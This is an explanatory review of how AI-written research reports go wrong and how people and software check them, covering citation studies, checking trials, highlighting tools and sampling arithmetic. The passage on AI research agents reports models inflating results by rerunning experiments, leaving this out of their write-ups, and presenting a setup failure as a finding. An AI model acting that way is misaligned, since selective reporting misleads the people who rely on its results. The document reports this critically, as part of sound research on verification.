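A low published score can come from a poor report or from mistakes by the judge. The judging instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that compares reports, guard against some of these mistakes. The judge must give separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. It can answer "partial" when a source supports only one component of the claim, and it must not treat a page that failed to load as evidence against the claim. A person marking up a report by hand could usefully make the same distinctions.

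### Invented sources

A link in a report can fail because the page has gone offline or because the model made up the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, distinguished these cases by looking up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy of the page.

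Rao and colleagues analysed answers from ten systems to a standard set of research questions. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links were invented. The deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, with about 15 invented links among the 113 in an average report. OpenAI's deep research system cited 41 links per report, of which one or two were invented and about three more had gone offline. Some of the "invented" pages may have been real, because the web archive they used doesn't hold every page. Rao and colleagues still think their rates are too low overall, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors.

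Most of these systems date from 2024 and 2025, and the problem has proved fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a small program that tests links, the models replaced most of the bad ones. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

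A link test wouldn't have helped check the books and journal articles cited in Deloitte's report, which have to be looked up in a library catalogue. It also can't detect an invented quotation.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

A working link may lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions drawn from a pool of 130. For each sentence and each page it cited, software checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows seven of the models.

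| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who checks that a few links open and lead to pages on the right subject would learn very little about the last column. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

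Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls a model could make. With two calls, the pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited statements. With ten calls the figure was 46%, and with 150 it was 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell less, from 80% with two calls to 58% with 150. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models were overloaded with information and mixed up facts from different pages.

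That is plausible, but the scoring may explain part of the decline. The software compared a sentence with each cited page separately. If a sentence combined facts from two pages, neither page would support all of it, and both comparisons would count as failures. A model that searches more probably writes more such sentences. The software also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it, which the model may not have intended. So the true rates are probably better than those in the table, though it is impossible to say by how much.

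### Where errors concentrate

The best evidence about where errors occur concerns how many sources a sentence draws on. In a deep research system, several agents, which are different language models or copies of one model, usually share the work. One condenses web pages, another writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared samples of each agent's sentences from three such systems with the material that agent had received.

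| What the agent did | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarised everything a search had returned | 62.0% | – | – |
| Wrote research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Wrote chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembled the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

These percentages are the share of sentences with a mistake, which could be a true statement that had lost its citation. The software's verdict matched people's on only 76% of 50 test sentences. Even so, the gap between summarising one document and combining several is very large. A stronger model doesn't explain the gap, because MS-Agent used GPT-5 nano, its weakest model, for the single-document summaries and the more capable GPT-5 mini for the chapters.

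In AI-Q, about 85% of the mistakes in the finished reports arose in the last step, when the orchestrator put the text together. Roughly 31% of those were statements its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. Together, these changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about five percentage points.

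In the invented Eastmere paragraph, the claim that nine other towns copied the scheme would therefore deserve more suspicion than the year of the closures. A model could find the year in one council document, but it would probably have to collect the nine towns from several pages and infer that they had copied Eastmere.

There is less evidence about other patterns. Min and colleagues found that models made more errors in biographies of little-known people, and more towards the end of a biography than at the start. They tested models from 2023, most of which wrote from memory. Systems that look things up may behave differently, and nobody seems to have tested whether the later pages of their reports contain more errors.

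Results also vary by subject. In DEER, deep research systems did better on artificial intelligence, engineering and psychology than on history and physics, but these differences are rough because each field had only about four tasks. Rao and colleagues, who had far more data, found that 5.4% of links were dead in answers about business and 11.4% in answers about theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine, where a wrong claim could do serious harm. Dead links are only an indirect sign of wrong claims.

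None of these studies gives a separate error rate for numbers or for quotations, which is surprising because political fact-checkers and magazine desks check both closely. Rao and colleagues found quotations that didn't appear on the cited page and wrote that such quotations need a separate study.

### Errors that claim-by-claim scoring misses

A report can raise its share of supported claims by saying less. Wei and colleagues tried to correct for this by also rewarding length, up to a number of facts K that a reader might want:

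P = supported facts ÷ all facts

R = supported facts ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Suppose K is 64. A text with 20 facts, all supported, has P = 1 and R = 0.31, so its F1 is 0.48. A text with 70 facts, ten of them unsupported, scores higher, at 0.90. The formula also treats all facts alike, so a report on Eastmere could reach K by naming streets and councillors and still leave out that injuries had fallen just as fast in the rest of the town.

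To help graders spot omissions, a specialist listed what a good report should contain for each DEER task, and a second specialist reviewed the list. When language models graded reports with these lists, the correlation between their marks and those of human experts rose from 0.64 to 0.73. Deep research systems received one of their lowest marks for defining a report's scope, which includes stating what it leaves out and what it assumes. Web search didn't help with reasoning. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's mark for integrity from 2.3 to 6.9 but lowered its mark for analysis from 5.7 to 5.1.

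A document can also describe all its evidence accurately and still draw conclusions that go further than the evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the results as if for a conference and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

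In one paper, the agent studied how to detect when a model's input data has changed in character since training. It tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would be useful. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". Someone checking the paper line by line could have confirmed each experiment without noticing the leap.

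The agent had sent its drafts to a second AI agent that saw only the finished paper, and this reviewer warned that six failed signals didn't prove the general conclusion. But the objection appeared among many minor ones, and the first agent gave it no special weight. Over some fifteen rounds of review, it mostly narrowed its wording and added caveats, although it needed better experiments. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, found it so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

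Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, but in October Owen and Bye (2026) reported something similar to such misconduct in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Working at the research group Epoch AI, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain in the human paper, after adjusting for the method's slower training. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

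Both models reran nearly identical experiments and reported inflated results. Picking the best of several runs inflates a result because scores vary by chance. If the variation follows a normal curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean, even if the method is useless. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both also played down the earlier work they had borrowed from. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, and the problem was what they left out. A checker who compared the best score in the text with the best score in the data would have found that they matched.

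An early mistake can also spread through a document. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The 22% figure was correct, as presumably was any sentence that repeated it, so a reader would have had to ask how the experiment produced the number to discover the problem.

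Scoring each claim separately works badly when one error causes others. Suppose the Eastmere report compares a full year of injuries before the closures with nine months after them. The percentage fall, the estimated savings and the recommendation would all be wrong. Software might count three errors or one, or none if it checks these claims only against the report's own table.

These studies are small. Kirgis and colleagues used two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had themselves already answered the same questions. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team say they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced their work. Owen and Bye tested the rediscovery of a single method. Inventing a method is also much harder than summarising published work, so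 an ordinary research report should contain fewer such failures.

Stronger models have appeared since. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two and four others on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard for an employee. Mollick (2026), who used Fable 5.2 before its launch, writes in the commentary *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. This is one user's impression, but if it is right, the citation figures above are too pessimistic for the newest models. A larger share of the remaining errors would be errors of judgment, which are hard to find by scoring single claims.

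### Whether a model's confidence can direct a checker

A checker could start with a model's least confident claims if the model's confidence matched its accuracy. OpenAI tested this match for GPT-4 in 2023 with multiple-choice questions. Before the last stages of training, the probability the model gave an answer was close to the chance that the answer was right. Training the model to be a helpful assistant made the match much worse. Readers of a report rarely see these probabilities, and have only words like "probably" to judge by.

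They can measure a model's confidence from outside by asking the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues published a method for this in *Nature* in 2024. Software groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If five answers agree, H is 0. If three agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, H is about 0.95. A high value suggests that the model is making something up, because a model that invents an answer is likely to give a different one each time.

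The method can't detect an error the model repeats consistently. A model trained on articles like the 29 in *Der Spiegel*'s archive might repeat their mistake about coffee every time, and H would be 0. Disagreement between answers is therefore a good reason to check a claim, but checkers can't safely skip a claim just because the answers agree.

No study here measured how well either kind of confidence predicts errors in a long research report. The two experiments with AI researchers suggest that a finished document may leave out the most useful doubts. In its working record, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. A reader of the write-up would hardly have guessed this. The AI reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues expressed plenty of doubt and never recommended accepting a paper. But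 both papers it reviewed were bad, so this doesn't show that it could have recognised a good one.

### How this differs from a human draft

Editors often notice when a writer has run short of material, because the prose becomes vague or awkward. AI reports give fewer such clues. OpenAI's deep research system scored 7.5 out of ten in DEER for format and style but only 5.3 for analysis. But the reviewers of the two AI-written papers complained about the writing as much as the reasoning.

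An AI report also usually comes without the notes a magazine checker would have, although the system may have kept a complete log of its searches and drafts. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading such logs to work out why their agents had failed. Even a shorter log can contain errors. In AI-Q, 71% of the sampled sentences in the research notes contained a mistake, so a claim that matches the notes may still not match the source web page.

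Omissions are hard to spot in either kind of text. A reporter who had stood outside Eastmere's schools might remember that half the parents were still driving to the next street, and add a sentence about it. A model that has only read the Transport Office's report will leave this out unless somebody has written it down.

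## Trials of people checking AI text with machine help

Software can compare every claim in a long report with evidence, but it rejects some sound claims and passes some false ones. A person must therefore decide which rejections to accept and whether to check any of the claims that passed. Researchers have tried several ways of presenting the software's output to that person. Most trials use single sentences, short answers or medical notes instead of long reports, and few of the participants are fact-checkers.

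### How well people check AI text alone

Huang and colleagues ran the trial that comes closest to checking a research report. PhD students wrote questions about their own specialties, then checked about 40 claims in each report on those questions. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers in the reports, including 120 in which they had planted an error, such as a citation to the wrong paper or a conclusion that ignored a qualification. The students knew there was a hidden test and that their full pay depended on it.

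The participants judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%), although they reported high confidence. They caught between 53% of the planted errors, if they accepted all 23 sound claims, and 73%, if they rejected all 23. Building the full set of 944 claims took experts more than 400 hours, or about 25 minutes a claim, including later rounds of rechecking.

Doctors did worse in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. A summary by epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors mishandled the errors, which suggests a detection rate of 25% to 35%. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that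 all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

Other medical studies are more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one that described treatment nobody had given, including a splint. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the false detail, but the least experienced did not. A single error is very thin evidence. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Transcription errors are probably easier to spot than false citations, because they often leave a word that makes no sense.

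### Automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

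The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the machine's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

The effect may be smaller for text because someone checking a sentence can open a source, whereas a radiologist who doubts a suggestion can only look at the same image again. It may be smaller still if the software makes the source easy to find.

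### Quotations with and without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested machine-assisted checking at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's chatbot, Gemini. Their AI checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes relevant passages, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. Its verdicts were right for 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers without its help were right for 75.1% and took about two and a half minutes a sentence. Both scores count missed errors and false alarms together.

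The researchers then gave nine groups different parts of the checker's output, while a tenth group worked unaided. The groups averaged 72 people. The table shows how often the groups were right about the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest.

| What people saw | Checker's verdict was right | Checker's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
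| Quotations, explanation and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

People who saw the verdict and the explanation gained the most when the checker was right, but its mistakes misled them, and overall they did no better than the unaided group. Quotations helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. They were the only form of help that clearly improved overall accuracy on these sentences, raising it from 69.3% to 73.3%. Showing people a plain list of search results, or two explanations that argued for opposite verdicts as in a debate, made no difference.

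The benefit disappeared with practice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped, and showing workers everything, including the verdict and the checker's confidence, made them less accurate on the doubtful sentences. Professional fact-checkers are probably more like these practised workers than like the beginners, so they may gain little from such an assistant.

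The interface in this trial also guaranteed that each quotation came from the web page. Quotations that an AI report supplies itself may not be as reliable, so the reader first has to confirm that they appear in the source.

### Explanations that hide mistakes

AI systems often justify their answers, and a good justification should make a wrong answer easier to recognise. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability. To measure it, they first ask raters to judge answers without seeing any justification. This sorts the answers into four groups: correct answers that raters accepted or rejected, and wrong answers that raters accepted or rejected. They then show the justifications and record the share of right judgments, v, in each group:

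error verifiability = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a reader accepts every answer. The reader's judgments are 90% accurate, but the error verifiability is only 0.5, because the reader is right about every answer in the two groups of correct answers and wrong about every answer in the two groups of incorrect ones.

In a small trial, 19 undergraduates each judged answers to competition mathematics problems, eight with a justification and eight without. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% of the time with them. The difference was only four judgments out of 152, so it isn't good evidence that justifications did harm, but they didn't help much.

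Zhu and colleagues used AI models as raters for most of their other results, after finding that the models agreed moderately well with the students. Stronger models' justifications were no easier to check and tended to score lower, mainly on wrong answers. For one small model, raters who had been fooled by a wrong answer recognised the mistake 72% of the time once they saw the justification. That fell to 60% after the model was trained further on which responses people preferred. The researchers suspect that this training makes all justifications more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

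*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) supports this account with human participants. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A contradiction in an AI report is useful to a checker, and asking a model to polish the text may remove the contradiction but leave the error.

Adding information reliably helped the AI raters, but rewriting justifications in a simpler or more structured style did not. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare several answers to the same question and point out where they disagreed, which raised error verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08. This didn't reliably work for factual questions, so for those they had a stronger model check each claim and label the doubtful ones in the text, which raised error verifiability by 0.03 to 0.09.

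Layout seems to matter more to people than to AI raters. In Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, 125 participants each reviewed ten solutions to school mathematics problems and had to find the faulty step if there was one. Those who read ordinary text scored 73.5% and took 65 seconds per problem, while those who saw the steps as an interactive diagram scored 85.6% and took 58 seconds. AI raters have no trouble reading dense text, which may be why better presentation didn't help them in the other study.

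Nine in ten solutions in Zhou and colleagues' collection contained an error, so participants had good reason to keep looking for one. The trial doesn't show how a diagram would help someone checking text in which only one claim in 20 is wrong.

### A second model as critic

After the PhD students had judged their claims alone, Huang and colleagues showed them the verdicts and reasoning of an AI checker and let them change their minds. In the first round, their score on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of claims:

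| Student's first verdict | AI checker right | AI checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (87 claims) | Kept all 64 | Kept 19, gave up 4 |
| Wrong (56 claims) | Corrected 32, kept 8 wrong | Corrected none of 16 |

This result is much better than the one Jain and colleagues got by showing people a verdict. The students knew the subject and had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. The researchers had also told them that both they and the AI made mistakes. Earlier experiments cited by Jain and colleagues found that making people decide first reduces automation bias. A reader can do the same by marking a claim before opening the software's comments on it.

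The bottom right of the table shows the main weakness of a second opinion. When the student and the AI checker both misjudged a claim, the student never corrected the mistake. The procedure raised an objection only when the two disagreed, so in most of these cases the student probably had no reason to look again.

Two more rounds with better checkers brought the score to 90.9%. No comparison group reread its claims without help, so some of the improvement could have come from rereading. But students corrected their errors only where the AI was right, which suggests that most of the improvement came from its evidence. The three rounds of review together took about half as long as the first unaided check.

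An AI critic can also read a whole paper and list what seems wrong with it. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested several systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so running two or three different systems is an easy way to find more errors. However, the study did not count false alarms, and a person who combines several lists also has to deal with the mistaken objections in each.

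Mistaken objections can take a while to resolve. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One scientist complained that an AI reviewer had misquoted the paper's author and then called the misquoted claim wrong. Another AI reviewer questioned the number 281, which was wrong, but missed the supplementary figure that gave the correct number, 69,281.

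In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which the researcher had made by deleting something from the paper. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in medical notes drafted from recordings of consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one fact and asked AI judges to score both, so guessing would put the faulty note lower half the time. Judges scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, depending on the judge's design, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing.

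Rewording the instructions didn't solve the problem, but having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. A more cautious version flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. Both missed most omissions. The lead author works for a company that sells AI evaluation, but the paper openly reports that even the best method works poorly.

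The evidence on whether people share this weakness is mixed. *For the record* describes omissions as particularly hard for clinicians to notice, but Fox and colleagues report that the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Either way, a person can use the two-step method. Before reading the Eastmere report's account of the Transport Office's document, a checker could list the document's five most important findings, then see which ones the report mentions.

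### Highlights and the text they leave unmarked

Some tools highlight the passages that deserve attention. Highlights can show which fact in a question each step of an answer relies on. In *HoT* (2025), such highlights helped 63 students check AI answers faster. Other highlights mark passages that the software rates as uncertain, on the assumption that a busy reader will look there first.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method of this second kind, warns that readers may reasonably assume somebody has checked the unmarked text, when nobody has. The unmarked text can include any error the model repeats consistently.

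No trial seems to have tested this worry with fact-checkers, but *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reports a close equivalent with professional translators. Twenty-four translators, twelve working in Dutch and twelve in Italian, corrected the same 64 machine-translated documents. For each language, three translators saw no highlights. The other nine were split into three groups of three, and each group saw a different kind of highlight: passages that earlier translators had changed, passages marked by a program trained to find errors, or passages where the translation model's uncertainty was high.

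The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, for example by adding a "not" or changing a number. Translators who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than translators who didn't. They weren't consistently faster, and most believed the highlights hadn't helped them find anything.

Sarti and colleagues also published how much text each group changed, so we can work out how much they edited outside the highlights. The table compares translators who saw a set of highlights with those who worked on the same passages without any.

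| Unmarked text that translators changed | Dutch, with highlights | Dutch, without | Italian, with highlights | Italian, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights from earlier translators' changes | 6% | 11% | 8% | 3% |
| Highlights from the error-finding program | 7% | 12% | 14% | 4% |
| Highlights from the model's own uncertainty | 8% | 12% | 11% | 4% |

Dutch translators who saw highlights changed a third to almost a half less of the unmarked text than those who didn't, which fits the worry that highlights lead people to neglect the rest of a text. But Italian translators who saw highlights changed about three times as much unmarked text as their colleagues, perhaps because the highlights made them suspicious of everything. Each group had only three people, so one unusually thorough translator could account for much of either pattern, and some of the changes were matters of style. The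 trial shows that highlights can draw attention away from unmarked text, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

Some translators noticed that the highlights had missed errors and reported "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence". This is sensible, but it loses the time the highlights were meant to save. As a compromise, checkers could check a few unmarked claims before switching the highlights on, to see how bad the unmarked text is and give at least part of it full attention. Nobody seems to have tested this.

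### Sending only the doubtful items to people

A machine first pass takes this idea further, because people check only the items on which the software's confidence is low. Jain and colleagues accepted their checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when several people judged each of those sentences with the help of quotations.

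That improvement amounts to about 69 more sentences judged correctly, and it took people roughly 100 hours. The checker misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, but only 111 of those mistakes were in sentences where its confidence was low. Nobody looked at the sentences containing the other 125, so accuracy would have reached only 93.5% even if people had judged every low-confidence sentence correctly.

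In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the method on harder material, including difficult science questions, long documents and transcripts in which someone might be lying. More than 420 online workers took part. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. Sending uncertain items to people raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, to 69.3%.

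People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so perfectly choosing between the person's answer and the AI's on each item would have brought accuracy to almost 78%. The AI's confidence was too similar for right and wrong answers to identify those items. Showing people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy on the least certain questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the AI alone scored 37.7%. People gained 17 points where the AI was right and five points where it was wrong, though the five-point gain could easily be chance.

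Breaking a question into parts and giving people only the uncertain parts added 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 on questions that required a web search, but nothing on detecting deception. Checking a report is more like the first two tasks.

A first pass can also set the order of checking without determining what to skip. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) examined two collections of English sentences translated into logical formulas, in which more than 40% of the translations were wrong. A language model labelled each translation correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposed a new formula for any it didn't label correct. The reviewer then checked the uncertain items first, the incorrect ones next and those labelled correct last.

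In the first collection, 90% of the formulas were right after the reviewer had looked at about 20% of them. In the second, 5% was enough. Checking the original items in random order would have required looking at 76% in either collection. However, the reviewer was simulated and never made a mistake, and part of the gain came from the model's own corrections.

Those corrections are risky when errors are rare. In a third collection, where every formula was already right, the method introduced errors into up to 5% of them. At that rate, it could add up to 15 errors to a report with 300 claims. Software should therefore flag claims in a mostly accurate report and leave the rewriting to a person.

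Used that way, the better of the two checking programs would reject 35 claims in the earlier example of a report with 15 wrong claims among 300, and 12 of those 35 would really be wrong. A person who catches 60% of errors would find about seven by checking the 35 rejected claims, but only one by checking 35 claims at random. A third of the claims they checked would be wrong, instead of one in 20, which should weaken the prevalence effect. Running the program on all 300 claims would have cost about $350 with GPT-4.1 at late-2025 prices, or about $60 with a less accurate version that checks ten claims at a time.

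Three wrong claims would remain among the 265 that the program passed. Any of them could be harmful, so a claim that a decision depends on is worth checking even if the program passed it.

### How fact-checking desks divide the work

Verdicts misled people more than quotations did in the trials, which gives some support to Full Fact's rule against asking a model whether a claim is true. *Der Spiegel*'s prototype flags doubtful statements for the magazine's checkers, and these flags resemble the highlights that the translators used. A checker who goes through the whole article anyway can treat a flag as an extra warning. But if an article would otherwise get only a quick look, checkers could end up checking only the flagged statements.

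### When a machine can check the whole argument

If an author writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can test every step against fixed rules, so people don't need to check the steps themselves. People still need to check that the formal statement means what the author intended.

This is harder than it sounds. Suppose a report claims that every street beside a school in Eastmere is closed to cars. A translator into logic might write

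∀x (Closed(x) → BesideSchool(x))

which means that every closed street is beside a school. That would be true even if Eastmere had closed only one such street and left all the others open. The correct formula reverses the arrow:

∀x (BesideSchool(x) → Closed(x))

Both are valid formulas, and a program will reason flawlessly from either.

Brunello and colleagues found 117 wrong translations among 275 items in the first of their collections, which many researchers use to test AI systems. Only 29 had faults of form, such as a missing bracket, that a program could easily detect. The other 88 formulas were well formed but meant something different from the English. Some items contained a story of about six sentences and counted as wrong if any part was wrong, so the error rate per sentence was lower. The two reviewers, both trained in logic, initially disagreed on whether the formula was correct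 in 9% of the items.

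## What sampling theory says about a partial check

A reader who checks part of a report and finds nothing wrong still has to decide how far to trust the rest. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how much trust a clean result justifies and finds that, for long documents, it is discouragingly little.

### The value of a clean result

Suppose that a document contains n claims, f of them false, and that a checker picks b claims at random and judges each one correctly. The first claim is true with probability (n − f)/n. If it is, n − f − 1 true claims remain among the n − 1 still to be picked, and so on. Multiplying the b fractions gives q, the chance that the check finds nothing:

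q = (n − f)/n × (n − f − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − f − b + 1)/(n − b + 1)

With ten claims, two of them false, and five checks, q is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, or about 22%.

The reader needs a different number, the probability that the document is reliable given that the check found nothing. This is the predictive value of a pass. It also depends on p, the probability the reader would have given before checking that the document had no false claims. Bayes' rule combines the two:

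predictive value of a pass = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose 200 documents make ten claims each, and half have no false claims while the other half have two. A check of five claims per document passes all 100 sound documents and about 22 of the faulty ones, so the predictive value of a pass is 100/122, or 0.82. If each document has 80 claims instead, still with two false ones in each faulty document, about 88 of the faulty documents pass. The predictive value then falls to 100/188, or 0.53, barely above the 0.5 chance that a document was sound before the check.

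The longer documents pass 94% of the time, compared with 61% for the shorter ones, which could make them look better. Padding a report with true but trivial statements makes it more likely to pass a check of fixed size.

The table shows how many checks a longer document needs. It again assumes even odds at the start and two false claims in a faulty document. The rows for 20, 40 and 400 claims come from the same formula.

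| Claims | Value after 5 clean checks | Checks needed for 0.8 | Checks needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |
| 400 | 0.51 | 200 | 267 |

A value of 0.8 takes half the claims, however long the document is, and 0.9 takes about two-thirds.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on artificial documents they assembled from claims that other researchers had labelled as supported or not. The results closely matched the formula's predictions. The labels stood in for a perfect checker, so the test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how well people would check real reports.

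Financial auditors seem to contradict all this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for auditing American listed companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, states that the total number of items being sampled from has virtually no effect on the sample size needed, unless that total is very small. In one of the standard's examples, an auditor who finds no faults in 60 items may conclude that the fault rate is probably below 5%. If the rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no faults only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

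Both are right, because the auditor is asking about an error rate, while Bańka and Chudziak are asking about a fixed number of errors. Finding no errors in 60 checks suggests that a report with 400 claims has fewer than 20 errors, and one with 4,000 claims fewer than 200. A reader who can tolerate a few errors per hundred claims needs about 60 checks whatever the document's length, but a reader whom two errors could ruin has to check most of the document.

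### Relaxing the assumptions

Vets have worked on the same problem for four decades, because a country that exports cattle may have to show that its herds are free from an infection after testing only some of the animals. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) write in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* that the simplest calculations assume the test is perfect and every animal is equally likely to be infected and equally likely to be tested. They add that these assumptions usually don't hold. Bańka and Chudziak make similar assumptions about claims, and also treat all errors as equally important.

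A real checker misses some of the errors in the claims they examine. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives a formula by Cameron and Baldock for a test that misses some infected animals. If d is the detection rate and the checker raises no false alarms, it becomes:

q = sum over y of [chance that the sample contains y of the false claims × (1 − d)^y]

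This is close to (1 − d × b/n)^f, which is easier to work out by hand. With a detection rate of 70%, five clean checks of ten claims give a predictive value of 0.71 instead of 0.82. Keeping the value at 0.8 for a document with 80 claims takes 57 checks instead of 40. Checking all 80 gives only 0.92, because the checker still misses both false claims 9% of the time. The PCAOB standard also says that an auditor can examine everything and miss an error, but that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. Given the detection rates in experiments, that seems too optimistic for checking claims.

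Checkers also raise false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound claims, a flawless document has a 13% chance of passing 100 checks (0.98¹⁰⁰). Vets retest every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out, and a checker can likewise return to the source before recording an error.

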